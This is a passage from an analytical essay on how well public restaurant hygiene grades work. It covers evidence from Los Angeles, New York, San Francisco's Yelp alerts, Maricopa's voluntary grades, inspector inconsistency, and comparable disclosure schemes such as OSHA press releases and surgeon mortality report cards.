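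This is the most favourable evidence on illness since the Los Angeles study, and it shares some of that study's weaknesses. Only one city was treated, and the outcome is again salmonella, which comes in outbreaks. An outbreak in the city late in the earlier period would have tilted the first trend line upwards and made the later one look like an improvement. The count also includes people who caught salmonella at home. If restaurants caused half the city's cases, a 24% fall in the total would mean restaurant cases had almost halved.

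The comparison has advantages over the one in Los Angeles. It covers ten years instead of five, and it uses reported infections, which are more numerous than admissions. A steady decline over several years is also less likely than a sudden drop to be the end of a single outbreak. But a placebo test on other large cities that did not introduce grades would make the result much more convincing.

On violations, Firestone and Hedberg cite evidence that sanitary conditions in the city's restaurants improved after grading began. They also cite evidence that 81% of adults had seen the cards. As in Los Angeles, the inspectors who record violations also decide the grades, and they differ in how strictly they mark.

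*What a Difference a Grade Makes*, by Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, found that restaurants with an A had higher sales and paid less in fines than those with a B. The grades therefore changed both the amount and the sources of the city's revenue, since higher sales bring in more sales tax and cleaner inspections bring in fewer fines. Because the paper compares restaurants with different grades, it measures what an A is worth to an owner, not whether grading made the city's kitchens cleaner overall.

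*Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (2024) compares US health agencies using a survey. It reports fewer restaurant outbreaks where agencies used letter grades, but more where they used numerical scores. This is probably because agencies that use scores differ in other ways, such as how well they detect outbreaks, which the researchers could adjust for only in part. The paper's explanation is that diners find numbers harder to interpret, which might explain why scores would not help, but hardly why they would cause outbreaks. Few agencies responded, and the paper describes its analysis as underpowered, meaning the sample was too small to detect differences reliably.

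### Compulsory display in Wales and Northern Ireland

The United Kingdom could provide a better comparison. England, Wales and Northern Ireland share the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme, which rates food businesses from 0 to 5. Wales has required businesses to display their ratings since November 2013 and Northern Ireland since October 2016, while display remains voluntary in England. A researcher could compare the change in Wales with the change in England over the same years, then check whether Northern Ireland followed the same pattern three years later.

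No published study appears to do this for illness, although the ratings are easy to obtain. According to *Field validity and spatial accuracy of Food Standards Agency Food Hygiene Rating scheme data for England*, they have been free to download online since 2012, and councils must upload recent inspections at least every 28 days.

Such a study would isolate the effect of display, since the public in all three countries could already look up ratings online. It would mostly measure the effect on businesses with poor ratings, because an English café with a 5 already has good reason to put the sticker in its window. But inspectors visit businesses more or less often depending on their last rating, so a simple average of inspection results would give too much weight to those visited most.

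Illness would be harder to measure. Los Angeles County, with roughly three times the population of Wales, had only about 400 hospital admissions a year for food poisoning in the mid-1990s. A Welsh study would so need to use laboratory reports instead, and records from well before 2013 to show whether an outbreak had distorted the comparison.

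## Do customers act on a low grade, and do restaurants respond?

Diners in Los Angeles responded to the grade cards, although the evidence that the cards reduced illness is weak. Jin and Leslie estimated from sales-tax records that, where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C.

Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Inspectors were already scoring kitchens, but diners had no easy way to see the scores, and a grade can affect customers' choices only if they see it when choosing.

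The average restaurant in the sample took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth about $13,000 more in sales than a B. An owner who kept 20 cents of each extra dollar after paying for food and staff would gain $2,600 a year, which might pay for some training and a better fridge but not for a new kitchen.

These estimates are more reliable than the illness results. The county inspected restaurants at random times, so the order in which they received cards was largely random. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare restaurants that had a card with others in the same county that did not yet have one.

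Where display was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think every restaurant had to show its card. Diners who saw no card would have assumed that the inspector had not yet visited, so an owner could hide a B without losing much business.

### San Francisco's scores on Yelp

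San Francisco's health department scores restaurants out of 100 and classes 70 or below as "poor". In early 2013 the review website Yelp began showing these scores on restaurants' pages. In October 2015 Yelp added a pop-up warning for 151 restaurants whose latest score was "poor". The warning began "Consumer Alert: Poor Food Safety Score!", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Yelp Beta Tests Poor Restaurant Inspection Alerts* (2015), and it covered the reviews until the reader closed it.

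Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, worked with Yelp and the city to measure the effect of each step. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change for restaurants that scored 70 or below with the change for the rest. Their main outcome was purchase intentions, measured by actions such as calling the restaurant or looking up directions to it. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low scorers by 12%, and the alert reduced them by a further 9%. Together, the two reductions would leave a restaurant with about 80% of its original purchase intentions.

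Luca (2016), in *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*, explains that the scores alone had a limited effect because Yelp gave them little space and readers had to click to see a restaurant's full history. He and his colleagues therefore designed the alert for restaurants with scores in roughly the bottom 5%.

The exact percentages depend on the statistical method. The table shows the ranges from two models in Dai and Luca's *Online Appendix for Digitizing Disclosure*.

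| Change for low scorers relative to other restaurants | After Yelp posted scores | After Yelp added alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase intentions | −12% to −15% | −7% to −9% |
| New reviews | −7% to −10% | −11% to −13% |
| Takeaway orders | not measured | −12% to −14% |
| Average star rating | no clear change | no clear change |

The estimates for takeaway orders are the least certain, because few restaurants took orders through Yelp. In one of the models, the effect of posting scores on purchase intentions is only just distinguishable from zero. The effect is clearer when Dai and Luca use the whole range of scores instead of a cut-off at 70. By that measure, a restaurant with a score of 70 lost about 10% of its purchase intentions relative to one with a score of 90.

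Two further comparisons suggest that people were reacting to the alert itself. Restaurants scoring 61 to 70 lost customer interest relative to those scoring 71 to 80, although the two groups' kitchens may not have differed much. Among restaurants without an alert, those scoring 71 to 75 did no worse than those with higher scores.

The study covers only Yelp users, and it measures calls and requests for directions rather than sales. But it tracks what those users did, which is better evidence than a survey asking whether they care about hygiene.

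### Whether the kitchens improved

If an alert drives customers to cleaner restaurants, it makes them safer but doesn't help anyone who still eats at the dirty one. In HeraldNet's *Yelp plans to highlight restaurants with poor safety ratings*, Luca said a big effect on food-borne illness would be very hard to achieve unless restaurants changed too.

Some of San Francisco's worst restaurants seem to have improved. After the alerts began, the chance that a restaurant with a poor score would get another at its next inspection fell by 11 percentage points. A restaurant that scores 65 on a bad day will usually score higher next time even without an alert, so Dai and Luca compared these restaurants with others that were reinspected after a poor score before alerts existed. The true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 22 points. Some of it may have come from inspectors hesitating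 to give a score that would now trigger a public warning.

The alerts did not noticeably change the next scores of restaurants that had scored 71 to 85. Dai and Luca also looked at closures, since a restaurant that closes can't get a second alert. About 11% of the restaurants they followed closed between 2014 and 2016. In most of their tests they found no clear link between poor scores and closing, but one test suggested that lower-scoring restaurants became more likely to close after the alerts began.

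A study from Louisville, Kentucky, gives stronger evidence that restaurants respond when their scores become easier to see. In June 2013 the city announced that it would send its inspection scores to Yelp. The scores had been on the city's website for years, so the public gained no new information. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (Makofske, 2017) compared independent restaurants with chains, whose customers need Yelp less because they already know what to expect.

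Makofske examined about 11,400 inspections. Relative to chains, independent restaurants lost 12% to 14% fewer points per inspection after the announcement and had 29% to 37% fewer critical violations, the kind most likely to make someone ill. A single critical violation meant a failed inspection, but restaurants failed only about 7% of inspections, so cutting critical violations by a third would prevent only about two failures per hundred inspections.

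The improvement in points had already appeared by the first inspection after the announcement, which suggests that many owners acted before they had lost much trade. Greater leniency towards every restaurant would not explain the improvement, because the chains' scores would have risen too. But inspectors may have felt more sympathy for small independent owners.

New York's restaurants also improved, but customers may not have been the main reason. Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015) found in *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* that the violation points that determine restaurants' final grades fell by about 17% when grading began. Results at initial, unannounced inspections got slightly worse at first and took about a year to improve. Restaurants that don't earn an A at the initial inspection are inspected again within a month, so owners can clean up before the final grade.

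The researchers found no clear effect on total restaurant sales. Sales rose after grading began, but so did other retail sales. In the first year, restaurants that had already posted a grade did not do significantly better than those still waiting for one. Rothbart and colleagues found that restaurants with an A outsold those with a B, but customers may have switched restaurants without spending more overall.

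New York restaurant owners also had reasons besides attracting customers to want an A. From January 2011 the city did not fine restaurants that earned an A at inspection, and it inspected them once a year instead of two or three times. Some of the improvement may have come from owners trying to avoid fines and inspections.

Even without an official grade, customers also put pressure on restaurants. Farronato and Zervas found in a study of Yelp reviews and inspections in New York that restaurants were less likely to sell out after reviews that strongly suggested poor hygiene. Restaurants more visible on review sites tended to have fewer violations of the kinds customers notice, such as pests and spoiled food, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026). Reviews revealed little about problems that only an inspector would see, so a grade is most useful for those.

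### Why restaurants with an A kept quiet

Economic theory predicts that firms with good quality will reveal it voluntarily. Suppose four restaurants deserve scores of 95, 85, 75 and 65, and diners who see no score assume the average, 80. The restaurants with 95 and 85 would do better to show their scores. Diners would then assume that the two silent restaurants average 70, so the one with 75 would show its score too. Only the restaurant with 65 would stay silent, and diners would infer that its score was low.

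If restaurants and diners behaved this way, compulsory display would be unnecessary. Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, unintentionally tested the theory when it introduced voluntary letter grades in October 2011. An inspector arrives without warning and asks the manager whether the restaurant wants a grade. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade on its website and gives the restaurant a card, which it does not have to display. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating" and the full list of violations.

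In *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016), Bederson, Jin and colleagues examined about 65,000 of these inspections and found that only 58% led to a posted grade. They worked out the missing grades from the violations, and about half of the restaurants that posted no grade would have had an A. Restaurants posted 66% of As, 49% of Bs, and 30% of Cs and Ds.

The theory fails in Maricopa partly because it depends on diners noticing when a restaurant has declined a grade and expecting the worst. Diners could learn that a restaurant had declined only by looking it up on the county's website. Some managers may have been absent when the inspector arrived, or too busy to think about the question, and restaurants received no grade by default. Habit also mattered, since 81% of restaurants that had posted a grade at one inspection did so at the next, and 71% of those that had declined did so again.

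A manager also had to decide before seeing the result, and a restaurant with an A had about a one-in-four chance of a lower grade next time. But Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with erratic records were no less likely to take part, so fear of an unexpectedly low grade doesn't seem to explain much.

Restaurants with better grades were more likely to post them, which fits signalling, meaning revealing one's quality through an action that weaker rivals have less reason to take. Restaurants with no violations were an exception. They posted their grades 60% of the time, compared with 67% for other A-grade restaurants.

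Bederson and colleagues attribute this difference to countersignalling, in which the best stay silent to stand out from the good. They borrow an example from job interviews in which Ana is outstanding, Ben is good and Carl is weak. Ana and Ben have high marks, and Carl has low ones. Each also has a confidential reference, which is certain to be excellent for Ana and poor for Carl but could go either way for Ben.

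Ben mentions his marks because, if his reference is poor, nothing else will distinguish him from Carl. Ana can leave hers out because her reference will distinguish her from Carl. Leaving them out also distinguishes her from Ben, for whom it would be too risky.

In Maricopa, online reviews could serve as the reference. Among the A restaurants listed on Yelp, 46% of those that declined a grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 23% of those that posted one. Those that declined also had better reviews. Bederson and colleagues found little sign that popular B restaurants were also less likely to take part, as they should have been if busy restaurants simply didn't bother with grades.

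Even so, countersignalling explains only the seven-point gap between the best As and the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a third of the restaurants with weaker As didn't disclose their grades. There is also no evidence that diners took a missing grade as a sign of confidence. Indifference and habit probably account for much more of the nondisclosure.

Maricopa's voluntary grades had no clear effect on hygiene either. Violations per inspection had been falling since 2007, and the trend did not visibly change when the grades began.

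### Where to show a mark, and whose to show

Inspectors in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Louisville had been scoring restaurants for years before the scores became more visible and customers or owners reacted. A scheme that publishes results only on a government website will therefore probably get a much weaker response than one that shows them where people make their choices.

The front door may no longer be where customers decide where to eat. The UK's Food Standards Agency found in late 2025 that 95% of food businesses in Wales and 92% in Northern Ireland displayed their rating on the premises, as the law requires. But fewer than a tenth of those with a website showed the rating there, and even fewer showed it on Facebook or Instagram. Still, 55% of people in the agency's mid-2025 survey said they had checked a business's rating, compared with between 41% and 44% over the previous four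 years.

A prominent mark can also mislead. According to *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure*, restaurants with high hygiene scores on Yelp lost customers relative to restaurants whose pages showed no score. In experiments, people mistook the scores for ratings of how healthy or tasty the food was, and a simple explanation reduced the confusion. A score may therefore hurt a clean restaurant if the label is unclear. This does not contradict the San Francisco study, which compared low scorers with high scorers, not with restaurants that had no score.

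Warning customers only about the worst restaurants avoids some of this confusion, because a pop-up about poor food safety is hard to mistake for praise or a comment on the menu. These alerts also affect few businesses. When Yelp extended its alerts to Chicago and Los Angeles, it limited them to the lowest 1% of scores, about 30 restaurants in Chicago, according to The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA*. But a restaurant just above the threshold has little reason to improve. San Francisco's results suggest that alerts improve the worst kitchens but not the middling ones, so they work better as an addition to ordinary scores than as a replacement.

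When display is voluntary, the businesses that customers most need to know about are the least likely to show their ratings. Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020) reported that in England almost three quarters of businesses with the top rating of 5 displayed it, compared with 31% of those with a 3 and a quarter of those with 0 to 2.

Even the low-rated businesses that display a sticker may be showing the wrong one. In 2025 the Food Standards Agency sent auditors to 413 English businesses rated 0 to 2. They found stickers at 71, and only one of them showed the current rating. Most of the others appeared to date from an earlier inspection. A downgrade has little effect on customers at the door if the business can leave its old sticker up. On Yelp, the latest score replaced the previous one without any action by the restaurant.

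An English diner can infer very little from a missing sticker. About 30% of businesses do not display one, but only 3% are rated 0 to 2. If 82% of those low-rated businesses have no sticker, as the audit found, they make up about one in twelve of all the businesses without one. A diner who avoided every café without a sticker would pass up about eleven acceptable ones for each bad one. Diners therefore have little reason to treat a missing sticker as a warning, so a badly rated café has little reason to worry about not displaying one. Requiring every business to display its rating would remove the ambiguity, and 86% of the English businesses the agency surveyed said this would be a good thing.

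## How far can the grades themselves be trusted?

Compulsory display helps diners only if the grade is a fair guide to the kitchen's hygiene. An inspector visits for about an hour, perhaps once or twice a year, and diners rely on the grade for months. If another inspector would have given a different grade a week later, the result depends partly on luck.

Ho tested the reliability of restaurant grades in *Fudging the Nudge*, using more than 700,000 inspections from ten American jurisdictions. His team looked most closely at San Diego County, which has graded restaurants since 1947, and New York City, which began in July 2010. Both follow the federal model food code and inspect restaurants about equally often, but their grades failed in opposite ways. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. New York's grades varied a great deal, but a restaurant's grade did little to predict its next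 one.

### How well one inspection predicts the next

In San Diego, a restaurant's score at one routine inspection explained about a quarter of the variation in scores at the next. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring at least 95 at the next inspection, compared with 47% for one that scored below 95. In New York, the first score explained less than 2% of the variation in the second. The chance of an A-range score at the next initial inspection was 37% for a restaurant that had scored in the A range, 27% for one in the B range and 20% for one in the C range.

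New York's grades were not purely random, since a restaurant in the A range was nearly twice as likely as one in the C range to score an A at its next inspection. But most restaurants in the A range did not score an A the next time. Higher scores are worse in New York, and Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, scored 23, 8 and 41 at successive inspections.

Owners who get a low grade have a reason to clean up, which would weaken the link between one score and the next. Ho therefore repeated the comparison using only restaurants that scored an A both times. The first score still explained about a quarter of the variation in the second score in San Diego and almost none in New York.

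### A restaurant that deserves an A

New York inspectors add points for each violation. A total of 13 or fewer earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. Suppose that a restaurant's true score is 12, meaning the average it would get if many inspectors visited on many days. Suppose also that individual scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two thirds of them fall between 7 and 17. Scores are whole numbers, so the boundary between an A and a B lies at 13.5:

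(13.5 − 12) / 5 = 0.3

Where lower scores are better, a restaurant whose average score is 0.3 standard deviations below the cutoff for an A deserves that grade. If its scores follow a normal curve, it will still miss the A 38% of the time.

If a restaurant misses an A, its grade then depends on its second inspection. The table shows how that inspection affects grades if no kitchen gets cleaner in between.

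| True score | Grade deserved | Chance of an A at the first inspection | Chance of an A by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | 86% | 98% |
| 12 | A | 62% | 85% |
| 16 | B | 31% | 52% |
| 20 | B | 10% | 18% |

The second inspection corrects the grades of most restaurants that were unlucky in the first, but it also gives an A to more than half of those with a true score of 16.

The standard deviation of 5 is an assumption, and probably too low. The standard deviation of all New York's scores was 15, and lasting differences between restaurants seem to explain little of that variation. With a standard deviation of 10, the restaurant that deserves an A would miss it at the first inspection 44% of the time.

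### Why inspectors disagree

Some of the variation in scores comes from the kitchen, which may be cleaner at three o'clock than at eight, but much of it comes from the inspectors. In 2009 New York's comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined 67 inspectors who had each carried out more than 100 inspections in a year. The average score was 25, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50. The city assigned inspectors at random, so differences between the restaurants they visited can't explain a gap that large.

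*Fudging the Nudge* suggests that New York's score sheet was too complicated. San Diego had one violation for rodents, insects and other animals, worth 2 or 4 points. New York had separate violations for rats, mice, roaches and flies, and each could carry 5, 6, 7, 8 or 28 points. Thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area carried 6 points, and thirty-one carried 7. The other eight jurisdictions had simpler sheets and more consistent results. Florida, where inspectors could cite more than a thousand violations, came closest to New York's inconsistency.

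This explanation is plausible but untested. New York had also used its scoring system for only a few years and collected far more in fines than most places. Ho acknowledged that only an experiment could show how much the score sheet mattered.

Inspectors can also abuse their discretion for money. Ho reports in *Does peer review work?* that 46 current and former members of New York's inspection staff pleaded guilty to or were convicted of extortion in 1988 and 1989, when the city had about 70 inspectors.

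### Why so many restaurants have an A

Of the 8,941 graded restaurants in Ho's San Diego data, eight had a B and none had a C. In the latest round of inspections, 703 establishments scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and two scored 89.

The near-absence of 89s suggests that inspectors were helping kitchens reach 90. Owners may have cleaned just enough to get that score, but they can't control a score to the nearest point, so kitchens aiming for 90 would sometimes end up with 89. One San Diego inspector told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that the inspector usually gave a warning instead.

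Evidence from other places points to the grades as the cause of the bunching:

- In New York 1,424 inspections ended with a score of 13 and 1,784 with a score of 14 before grading. Afterwards 3,923 ended with 13, the highest score that earns an A, and 1,416 with 14.
- When Louisville lowered its cut-off for an A from 93 to 90 in 2011, the bunching moved with it.
- El Paso, Austin and Seattle scored restaurants at the time but did not grade them, and their scores showed little sign of bunching at the thresholds for closure or re-inspection.

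Bunching makes a rising share of As, such as the increase from 58% to 83% in Los Angeles, hard to interpret, because cleaner restaurants and more lenient inspectors can produce the same figures. Suppose 58 of 100 restaurants have an A. That number would rise to 83 if 25 of the others threw out old food and repaired their fridges. It would also rise to 83 if nobody cleaned anything but inspectors overlooked one small violation at each of 25 restaurants that would have scored 88 or 89.

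A county can raise its share of As by lowering the cut-off, as Louisville did twice in 2011, ending at 85. The timing of inspections can raise the share too. If a restaurant scores 28 or more (a C), New York returns after three to five months instead of a year. If inspectors gave out As and Cs by coin toss, and each A lasted 12 months and each C four, about 75% of the cards on display at any moment would be As.

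To tell whether higher grades reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient grading, researchers need evidence that the grading inspector does not control, such as a score from a second inspector who visits the same kitchen without knowing the first result. Jin and Leslie's check on building faults in Los Angeles was a partial substitute, but it covered only the first year of the grade cards.

Grades can still be useful when almost everyone has an A. Ho points out that a B in San Diego was a strong warning because it was so rare. But the grades didn't help diners choose among the other 99.9% of restaurants. He suggested raising the cut-off for an A to 95 and printing on the card the share of restaurants that received each grade.

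### Re-inspections and appeals

A San Diego restaurant with a low score could pay $142 an hour for a new inspection. Ho found 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90. Half of them were back above 90 within about a week, and nearly a quarter within a day. Diners could see the B at these restaurants only during those few days.

New York restaurants that did not earn an A at the second inspection could hang a card reading "grade pending" until a hearing. Most did, and almost no restaurant inspected in December 2011 was displaying a B or a C. The *New York Daily News* reported that several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts had avoided grades by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city did not grade.

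A hearing is a restaurant's nearest equivalent to the ZLint rerun that cleared D-Trust. New York City tells owners they can challenge any of an inspector's observations or conclusions. By comparing successive copies of the city's database, Ho found more than 6,000 inspections whose scores later dropped, usually by about 10 points. In 117 cases, a score above 27 fell to zero. If hearings mainly corrected inspectors' mistakes, a restaurant's scores should have become more consistent after hearings, but Ho found no clear sign of this.

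Silver, Rothbart and Bae (2021), in *By the Letter of Law?*, studied the same appeals by comparing restaurants with scores just either side of a grade boundary. They used 222,527 inspection records from 2007 to 2014, according to the abstract reprinted in barfblog's *Face the face*. Restaurants were more likely to have violations reduced when a grade was at stake, and small differences in score near a boundary had a large effect on the outcome. Professional representatives who appeared repeatedly at hearings helped restaurants argue over the rules. Owners near a boundary have more to gain and may simply prepare better cases. Even so, a posted A may partly reflect skilled representation as well as the kitchen's hygiene.

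Restaurants later had more to gain from winning an appeal. The NYC Hospitality Alliance, a trade body, counts among its achievements a waiver of fines for restaurants that get an A on appeal for their initial inspection.

Grading moved inspectors from dirtier restaurants to cleaner ones. Before grading, between 8% and 15% of New York's inspections were compliance inspections, which checked whether restaurants with the worst scores had fixed their problems. Afterwards the share fell below 5%, while re-inspections to settle grades rose sharply, and 58% of those went to restaurants that had first scored in the B range. The city also planned to hire 20 more inspectors and brought forward the next full inspection of restaurants that scored poorly, so the worst restaurants may have lost less attention than the percentages suggest. But Ho's later article on peer review cites a 2015 audit which found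 that the city had missed the required timing for half of its follow-up inspections.

### When the mark is out of date

After a re-inspection, different sources can also show different grades for the same restaurant. When Yelp extended its hygiene alerts to Los Angeles County, more than 70 businesses received one. According to barfblog, NBC Los Angeles found that at least five of them had an A or a B at their latest inspection. Yelp said it got new data from the county about once a week, so a warning could have stayed up for days after a restaurant improved.

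A prominent Beverly Hills restaurant received a C, paid for a re-inspection and got an A. The C then disappeared from the county's website, although the county is supposed to publish a restaurant's inspection history. Anyone who looked up the restaurant there would not have learned that inspectors had recently found it much dirtier.

### Whether an unreliable grade can still improve kitchens

Defenders of grading can reply that even an inaccurate grade can make owners work harder. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *NYC Lowers Fines in Restaurant Grading System, Again* reported that New York's programme had received credit for safer food, although owners complained about inspectors' discretion.

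The arithmetic partly supports them. If an owner cleans up enough to lower the restaurant's true score from 16 to 12, the chance of an A at the first inspection rises from 31% to 62% when scores have a standard deviation of 5, and from 40% to 56% when it is 10. The less reliable scores cut the gain by about half, but the owner still has a reason to clean. For a much dirtier kitchen, unreliable scores can strengthen the incentive. Lowering a true score from 28 to 24 raises the chance of an A from almost zero to 2% with a standard deviation of 5, and from 7% to 15% with a standard deviation of 10.

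This assumes that owners think cleaning improves their odds. An owner who thinks grades are a matter of luck may not bother to clean. In a survey by New York's council speaker, 66% of the restaurateurs who replied rated the system "poor", as did 59% of those with an A. The respondents were not a representative sample.

Ho answered that if grades had improved hygiene in ways the scores missed, complaints about restaurants to the city's phone line should have fallen, and they did not. But his data ended in December 2011, less than 18 months after grading began. Meltzer and colleagues found that results at initial inspections took about a year to improve, so he may have stopped too early. Their evidence, however, comes from the same inspectors whose consistency is in doubt.

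Owners' extra effort also has to address the causes of illness. A Seattle study found that poor inspection scores were associated with outbreaks, while a Tennessee study found no significant link between scores and illness. A 2016 study by Petrona Lee and Craig Hedberg, whose abstract is on barfblog, examined a restaurant chain involved in a salmonella outbreak in Illinois. The 23 branches linked to cases had no worse inspection results than the others. The cause was probably contaminated fresh produce from an approved supplier, which kitchen inspectors would have been unlikely to catch.

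### Getting inspectors to agree

Ho later worked with the health department for Seattle and King County on a randomised trial of peer review. Starting in 2014, a randomly chosen half of the department's food inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and each scored the kitchen independently. The department then used the differences between their scores to plan their training.

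Ho reports that two inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed nearly 60% of the time. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors shrank.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of score sheets, because participants were chosen at random. It also shows that a trend in scores can be misleading, since a city that trained its inspectors this way would record more violations and appear to have dirtier restaurants. The trial tested whether inspectors became more consistent, but not whether their scores predicted illness better.

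When King County introduced restaurant ratings in 2017, it adjusted them for differences between inspectors. Public Health – Seattle & King County (2018) explained that the county applied a formula to years of inspection data to identify tougher and easier inspectors, then changed the cut-offs for the areas they covered, usually by postal code. Suppose one inspector gives an average of 20 points and another 10, and lower scores are better. A restaurant with 15 points from the first inspector may deserve a better rating than one with 12 from the second, because 15 is better than the first inspector's average and 12 is worse than the second's.

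Adjusting scores for an inspector's strictness is difficult because one inspector often covers a whole neighbourhood. If an area's scores are high, the inspector may be strict or the kitchens may be dirty, and an adjustment that assumes strictness would hide poor hygiene. King County called its method "rating on a curve" and said that it showed diners how a restaurant compared with others nearby. That helps diners choose between restaurants on the same street but is less useful for choosing between neighbourhoods. Sending different inspectors to the same restaurants, as the peer-review trial did, would help to separate strict inspectors from dirty kitchens.

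The department reported that perfect scores rose from 52% to 55% in the first year. That increase can be doubted for the same reason as the rise in Los Angeles.

The county seems to have dropped the adjustment since. King County's *Food safety rating system* now lists one set of cut-offs for each class of restaurant and says the same standards apply throughout the county. As another safeguard, the county still rates restaurants that cook from scratch on the average of their last four routine inspections. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation. In the New York example, a restaurant with a true score of 12 would miss an A 27% of the time instead of 38%.

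Averaging inspection scores slows downgrades. In King County, an average of up to 3.75 points earns "Excellent". A restaurant with three perfect inspections could therefore score 15 points at the fourth, average 3.75 and keep the top rating.

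## What do other schemes of public marks show?

Nobody appears to have checked whether distrust of one certificate authority (CA) made the others more careful. The economist Matthew Johnson has studied a similar question in workplace safety, looking at how American firms behaved after a regulator's press release named a neighbouring firm for endangering its workers. Research on hospitals, nursing homes, schools and clinical trials addresses two other questions, whether a rated party can improve its mark in ways that harm others and whether a public record changes much when nobody punishes poor performers.

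### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety rules in 29 states. It can inspect only a small share of workplaces, and its penalties averaged about $4,600 per inspection from 2009 to 2013. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in three. About 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff.

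Some regions had already used the cutoff for years. In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. OSHA's press release listed missing guardrails and makeshift wiring, and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened near firms with penalties just above the cutoff and near firms just below it. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but the first was much more likely to end up in the newspaper. This regression discontinuity design works only if nobody can push a penalty to one side of the cutoff. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, and Johnson found none of the bunching that Ho found in San Diego's restaurant scores.

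Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation for other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined firm. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbours if the firm's penalty had crossed the cutoff. But regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual release was therefore about four times as large:

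0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Neighbours of firms just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release cut violations by about 73%.

Several checks support this result. Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors, which had less reason to read about the case. When he moved the cutoff to arbitrary amounts, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, penalties above $40,000 improved neighbours' compliance in the two regions that already used that cutoff, but not elsewhere.

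Earlier research had estimated that an OSHA inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. Firms therefore seem to have responded more to news about a neighbour than to an inspection of their own. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, up from 40 or more in the 2017 draft. The draft counted only the 20 or so neighbours that OSHA inspected in each area, and Johnson noted that this probably made its estimate much too low. Press releases still depend on inspections, because OSHA has to find violations before it can publicise them.

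Johnson also looked at harm, using inspections that OSHA opens after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three workers in hospital. This measure depends much less on an inspector's judgement than a count of violations does. In the three years after a penalty above the cutoff, neighbours had 0.13 fewer such accidents per area, 47% fewer than in the comparison areas. But the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero and too large to take literally. The chance of a press release rose by 26 percentage points, so the estimate implies that each release prevented 0.5 accidents, when the comparison areas had only about 0.28 accidents each. The press releases may well have prevented injuries, but we can't tell from these data how many.

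The named firms also seem to have improved, although Johnson had few repeat inspections to go on and called that result suggestive.

Pressure from customers or a gatekeeper doesn't explain these results well. Johnson found improvements only in areas where unions were strong, including at workplaces without a union. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) gives his explanation that bad publicity helps workers make demands and that unions strengthen their bargaining position. Violations not named in the press release fell at least as much as those that were. This counts against the alternative explanation that managers were learning which rules OSHA was enforcing most strictly, because they would then have fixed the named violations first. A public downgrade may therefore do little if the people who care about it have no power over the firm.

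Publicity of this kind also depends on the regulator's willingness to continue it. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reported in February 2025 that OSHA had issued no press releases since 16 January, just before the change of president. The agency was naming violators again by early 2026 (OSHA, *News Releases*). Certificate Transparency (CT) would be harder to pause, because browsers require it.

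### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

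An invented example shows why this adjustment matters. A surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker patients, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients and takes ten more healthy ones, the rate falls to 1.9%, although no operation has become safer. If 20% of the ten rejected patients die without surgery, two of them will die, compared with one if they had been operated on.

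The adjustment does not fully remove the surgeon's advantage, because a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the state's records omit, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is. Surgeons may also avoid risky patients even when the adjustment is right on average, because a few unlucky deaths could put them at the bottom of a published ranking.

Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York once the report cards appeared. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that this was partly because of which patients got surgery. Since surgeons can refuse to operate on a patient, they studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. They used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994. Their data covered almost 1.8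 million heart attack patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

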